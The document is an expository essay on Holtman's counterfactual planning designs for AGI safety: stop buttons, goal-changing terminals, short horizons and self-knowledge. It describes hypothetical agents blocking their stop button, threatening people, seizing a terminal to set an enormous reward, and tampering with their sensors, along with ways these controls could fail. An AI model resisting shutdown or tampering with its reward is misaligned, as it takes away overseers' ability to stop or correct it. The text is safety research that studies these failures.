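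A simulation can also fail to finish if the simulated agent deliberates by running its own simulations, which contain further agents running further simulations, and so on without end. Supplying the agent's action solves this for the current decision, but the agent still needs a rule for making later decisions in the simulation without deliberating.

### Counterfactual planning

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses separate world models to design safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at solving problems in general. Holtman's agents find the best action in a model that their designers have deliberately made different from the real world, then take that action in the real world.

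Holtman defines a counterfactual with two diagrams. Each consists of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for determining the value of each variable. Diagram f describes a factual world. Someone then copies f, changes part of it and calls the result c, which describes a counterfactual world with variables of its own. In his example, a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. In f both dice are ordinary, and in c the red die has a 6 on every side. If S_f and S_c are the scores in the two worlds, then

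P(S_c > S_f) = 5/6.

This holds if the green die lands the same way in both worlds, because the score in c is then higher unless the ordinary red die also shows a 6. The diagrams don't show how the two green throws are related. If they were independent, the probability would be 20/27, or about 0.74. People make the same kind of assumption when they say you would have won if you had bet on the coin. An agent that compares averages doesn't need the assumption, because the average score is 7 in f and 9.5 in c either way.

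To describe an agent that learns, Holtman uses one diagram for the learning world and another for the planning world. The learning world is where the agent acts. It contains the agent's surroundings, its actions and a record of what it has observed. A machine learning system turns this record into a function L, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The planning world is a model that the agent builds afresh at each step. It starts from the current state, uses L to work out what follows, and assigns a reward R to each step. The value of a policy π in this world is

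U(π) = E( R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent then follows

π* = argmax U(π),

the policy with the highest value, using a fixed rule to break ties. Finding it exactly is usually impractical, so a real agent would use an approximation.

Taylor's puzzle doesn't arise in this calculation because the planning world doesn't contain the agent's program. Actions there come from whatever function replaces π. To evaluate going right, the agent inserts a function that goes right, without supposing that its program, or the calculation of π*, has a different result. The inserted function also provides the actions for all later steps, so the simulated agent never has to run simulations of its own.

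Holtman's factual planner, whose planning world is as accurate as its learning system can make it, also has this advantage. The changes that make a planner counterfactual serve other purposes. An agent with an ordinary planning model already avoids impossible suppositions, provided that the model leaves the agent's policy blank.

In this framework, a planner with an accurate estimate of the current state takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because planning begins from that state, in which box B is already full or empty. The function L depends only on the state and the action, which makes it hard to represent surroundings that respond directly to a policy, such as other drivers who push in front of a self-driving car because they know it will always give way.

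### Planning only a few steps ahead

The simplest counterfactual planner, the short-horizon planner, differs from the factual planner only in that its model of the future stops after N steps instead of continuing forever. The agent itself will go on acting for much longer than N steps.

In an invented example, a factory robot makes 10 paperclips per step, but it could instead spend five steps building a machine that makes 100 per step from then on. With γ = 0.9, making paperclips by hand forever is worth 100 and building the machine is worth about 590, so the factual planner builds it. A planner with N = 5 evaluates only the five building steps, which produce no paperclips, so it never starts. With N = 6, building the machine is worth about 59 and working by hand about 47, so the robot builds it.

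Holtman lists several benefits of a short horizon, though he considers them rather modest. The agent won't start long schemes to acquire new abilities, so people overseeing it can interpret its actions more easily. A reward function that is wrong about the distant future does no immediate harm. If the agent ever came into open conflict with people, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

A reader of Holtman's work pointed out that human planning has no fixed time step. "I will go to the store" is a single thought that covers a large and unpredictable number of movements. Holtman proposed treating each such chunk as a small policy that ends at some point, and having the agent learn how long each chunk tends to take. The agent could then add up the estimated times and stop planning near the horizon. This method requires the agent to estimate durations, but he expected them to be fairly easy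 to learn from time-stamped records.

### An emergency stop button

Holtman's main example is an agent with a stop button. In its learning world, a variable records whether the agent is in "go" or "stop" mode. Pressing the button switches it to "stop", and from then on the agent does nothing. Its planning world has no such variable. Simulated people can still press the button, but the simulated agent keeps acting as before.

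Suppose the paperclip robot expects someone to press the button at the end of the current step, and it could spend the step blocking access to the button. The invented figures below again use γ = 0.9.

| Planning world | Make paperclips now | Block the button first |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the button stops the agent | 10 | 90 |
| Pressing the button has no effect | 100 | 90 |

A robot that plans with an accurate model blocks the button. Holtman's agent makes paperclips, and stops when someone presses it.

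Only the simulated agent in the planning world has the paperclip reward, and the button can't stop that agent. The real agent, in the learning world, just does what the simulated agent would do. Someone might object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that the button could prevent it from achieving its goals, and would remove it, but Holtman replies that this confuses the two agents. If the real agent must have a reward function, it could be one that gives 1 for following its actual policy and 0 for anything else, and by that standard the agent is perfectly rational.

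Holtman's agent can know all about the button and predict when people will press it, so the design doesn't rely on keeping the button secret. A curious agent would probably discover a hidden button, and its designers would then have to worry about how it would respond. Holtman's agent plans with a model that is wrong about what happens after the button is pressed. Learning more about its surroundings doesn't correct this error, because the designers built it into the structure of the planning world.

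The agent may still have indirect reasons to interfere. It might plan to threaten people into making paperclips, and its model might correctly predict that the threats will work better if nobody can reach the button. If a learning error made L predict that pressing the button would set off explosives in the paperclip factory, the agent would also try to protect the button. Holtman therefore adds two automatic stops, one after a set length of time and one when U(π*) exceeds a limit, which he treats as a sign that the agent has become too powerful. The agent would have no reason to give stop buttons to any other agents it builds, so Holtman considers how to stop them an unsolved problem.

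### Changing the agent's goals

Another of Holtman's agents has a terminal through which people can replace its reward function when they discover a mistake. The agent can also use the terminal. Suppose it can either make 10 paperclips or enter a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at every step, whatever happens. If its planning world calculates each future reward with the function in the terminal at that time, the agent enters the new function. It would even start a fight over the terminal with only a 1% chance of winning.

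Holtman changes the planning world so that today's function determines all the rewards in it. The agent then gains nothing by entering the enormous function, so it makes paperclips. If people change the function, the agent finds the new one at its next step, builds a new planning world with it and pursues the new goal. It accepts corrections but has no direct reason to cause or prevent them.

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) had already made an agent behave the same way by adding a complicated balancing term to its reward. Simulations revealed a side effect in the agent's planning world, where nothing people enter into the terminal changes the simulated agent's goals, and in one case they physically attack that agent. The real agent bases its actions on this simulated conflict, with results that Holtman calls counter-intuitive.

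Whenever designers supply their own starting state or rules, they change one part of the world and leave the rest accurate, including the people in it. These simulated people may notice the change and respond to it. The more accurate they are, the more likely this becomes.

A similar design can answer questions. An AI system built to predict accurately may choose a prediction that comes true because people read it. Holtman's version plans in a world where its screen always stays blank, so it gives the answer that would be most accurate if nobody saw it. But the real screen is never blank, so the system's record has no examples of what happens when it is blank. Holtman suggests using occasions when the system answered an unrelated question, since those answers gave people no more information than a blank screen would.

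### Leaving self-knowledge out

Every entry in the agent's record shows what it did in some state, so a second learning system could use these entries to learn the agent's policy. Holtman accepts this, but none of his planning worlds uses the learned policy. People sometimes worry that a machine that understood itself well enough would get confused about free will and break down. He thinks such questions have no bearing on the safety of his agents, because they plan without calculating what they themselves will do.

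This knowledge would be dangerous if it got into the learned function L by accident. Suppose L ignored the action supplied by the policy and moved the simulated arm according to a prediction of what the agent's computer would do. Every policy would then have the same value, so the planner would have no basis for choosing between them. Holtman expects the agent with the stop button to freeze in this case. If L gave equal weight to the supplied action and the predicted one, the agent would have a reason to guard its button, because the predicted computer stops when someone presses it.

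An agent might gain this knowledge by observing its own hardware or reading its design documents on the internet. Its record can't easily rule out such a mistake, because the action taken matches the output of the agent's computer in every entry. Holtman requires L to be approximately right for every combination of state and action, including ones that never occurred. He argues that a preference for simpler functions will usually produce the right kind of L when the record is large enough, especially if the agent sometimes explores at random.

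The robot that knew its own program couldn't suppose a different action without contradicting a theorem. Holtman's planner has a statistical problem instead of this logical one, because it has to learn what its actions do from a history in which it only took the actions its program chose. Engineers know much more about such statistical problems, but they can't test every combination in a complicated environment, so they can't be certain that L is right.

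### A specification, not a theory

Critics often complain that standard models of agents ignore the possibility that an agent could change its own program. In Holtman's diagrams, too, the agent's actions never alter the policy function in its computer, so the diagrams are false as a theory of how a real machine fits into the world.

Holtman reads the diagram of an agent as a specification rather than a theory. He illustrates the difference with the dice game. Suppose someone throws two ones and records a score of 12. This refutes the game's diagram if the diagram is a theory, but if it is a specification, the player has made a mistake. In the same way, the diagram of an agent specifies what engineers should build, and part of their job is to make sure nothing alters the policy function.

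This answers the complaint about the model, but engineers still have the difficult task of stopping the agent from tampering with its own computer. The paperclip robot's reward depends on a signal from a sensor, so its plans may include breaking into the computer to change the reading. Holtman proposes capping the reward per step, so tampering can never gain more than some total B, and surrounding the computer with alarms that trigger a penalty of 200 × B. Even if the agent had a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms, the expected penalty would be 2 × B, which is more than tampering could gain. The calculation assumes that the agent's model predicts the alarms accurately. Holtman does not claim to reduce the risk to zero, and recommends several independent safeguards.

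Reading the model as a specification also limits what Taylor's robot can learn from it. A designer can specify a planning world with no program in it, and the robot will choose sensibly. But when the robot later asks whether it could have taken Y, the design shows only that Y had a certain value in a model. Holtman is designing machines, so he doesn't try to explain what people mean by "could have".

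### Who fixes the structure

A reader of Holtman's forum series *Counterfactual Planning* (2021) doubted that designers could edit the world model of a real AGI. The reader imagined this model as an enormous network of concepts that the machine had learned. To remove "I get turned off" from the network, designers would first have to find it. The machine might then reinvent the concept, or represent it in four unconnected ways. The reader asked whether Holtman expected programmers to write the world model by hand.

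In this design, programmers specify only certain key parts of the world model. They decide that it has states, actions and rewards, and how arrows connect them. The learning system fills in only what happens inside each state. Programmers don't need to find the machine's concept of being turned off, because the policy chooses the actions in the planning world whatever the simulated button does.

This is a good answer for an agent with a separate planner. Holtman says such agents, called model-based in machine learning, could become counterfactual planners with fairly natural modifications. It is less helpful for agents that learn directly which actions to take, without building a model to plan in. Designers could in theory train such an agent to imitate a counterfactual planner, but he warns that the training might take impossibly long. He thinks the stop button would be easy to add to them.

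The design can also work with models that people can't read. Holtman requires only that designers can extract simulated sensor readings from the planning world, and that these match the readings the real sensors would give. The reward function can use these readings even if nobody understands the rest of the simulated state. But nobody could then inspect the model to check that it doesn't include a prediction of the agent's own computer.

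Some of Holtman's other proposals require a readable model. For example, if the planning world contained a list of physical objects, designers could add a barrier around the agent's computer without building a real one. They could also give the simulated people powerful weapons, so that the agent would expect to lose a fight. Holtman warns that the weapons might make the agent with the terminal more dangerous.

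The toy simulations of the 2020 agent are the closest thing to a test of counterfactual planning. Holtman's list of forum posts, which runs to December 2021, includes no implementation, and nobody appears to have published one since. It is therefore unknown how well the separation between hand-written structure and learned detail would hold up in a capable system.

### Treating oneself as someone else

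Like the sandbox, a 2026 forum post starts from people's ability to imagine actions they don't expect to take. A cook who is almost certain not to touch a hot stove still has a detailed idea of what touching it would be like, and so wears gloves and turns the stove off. An idealised agent that knows what it will do can't use such an idea, and may take the five-dollar bill instead of the ten.

The post considers whether active inference would help. In this theory, agents act to bring about the observations they consider likely. This seems to fit the cook, who works to keep a burn unlikely. But an active inference agent takes the ten only if it already expects the ten to be better. The author wants to know what makes an agent's decisions reliable, and doesn't think that having the right expectations from the start explains it.

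The author suggests that agents simulate their options by treating themselves, or copies of themselves, as outsiders, which the post calls external reference. An agent that deals with others already needs a way to work out what they might do and what would follow, and it could apply the same method to a version of itself that takes the five. People may also treat their past and future selves this way. Someone setting an alarm clock estimates how sleepy they will be tomorrow, much as they would for another person, and someone who stays up too late may feel that they have let an earlier self down. The author hopes that a single theory could eventually cover cooperation between people and between one person's past and future selves.

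The post doesn't explain how an agent comes to represent something as external, and its author admits that the proposal only pushes the problem further back. The outside view may also not be enough by itself. If Taylor's robot had read another robot's program and calculated that it returns X, supposing that the other robot returns Y would contradict mathematics, just as it would for the robot's own program. People can easily imagine one another acting differently partly because they have never read each other's programs. A robot that knows a program completely, whether its own or another robot's, has to leave something out of its model to suppose that the program returns something else.

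*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, another forum post, does this more definitely, using substitute programs like those described earlier for proof-based agents. The agent numbers its decisions. For each action, the substitute is a copy of the agent as it was when created, except that when it reaches the decision with the current number, it immediately takes that action.

The agent's choice depends on when the copy replaces it in the model. If the copy replaces the agent from the moment the agent is created, a predictor who examines the agent later will examine the copy, so in Newcomb's problem the agent will take only box B. But if the predictor finished studying the designers' plans before the agent was built, the forecast will be the same for every copy, and the agent will take both boxes.
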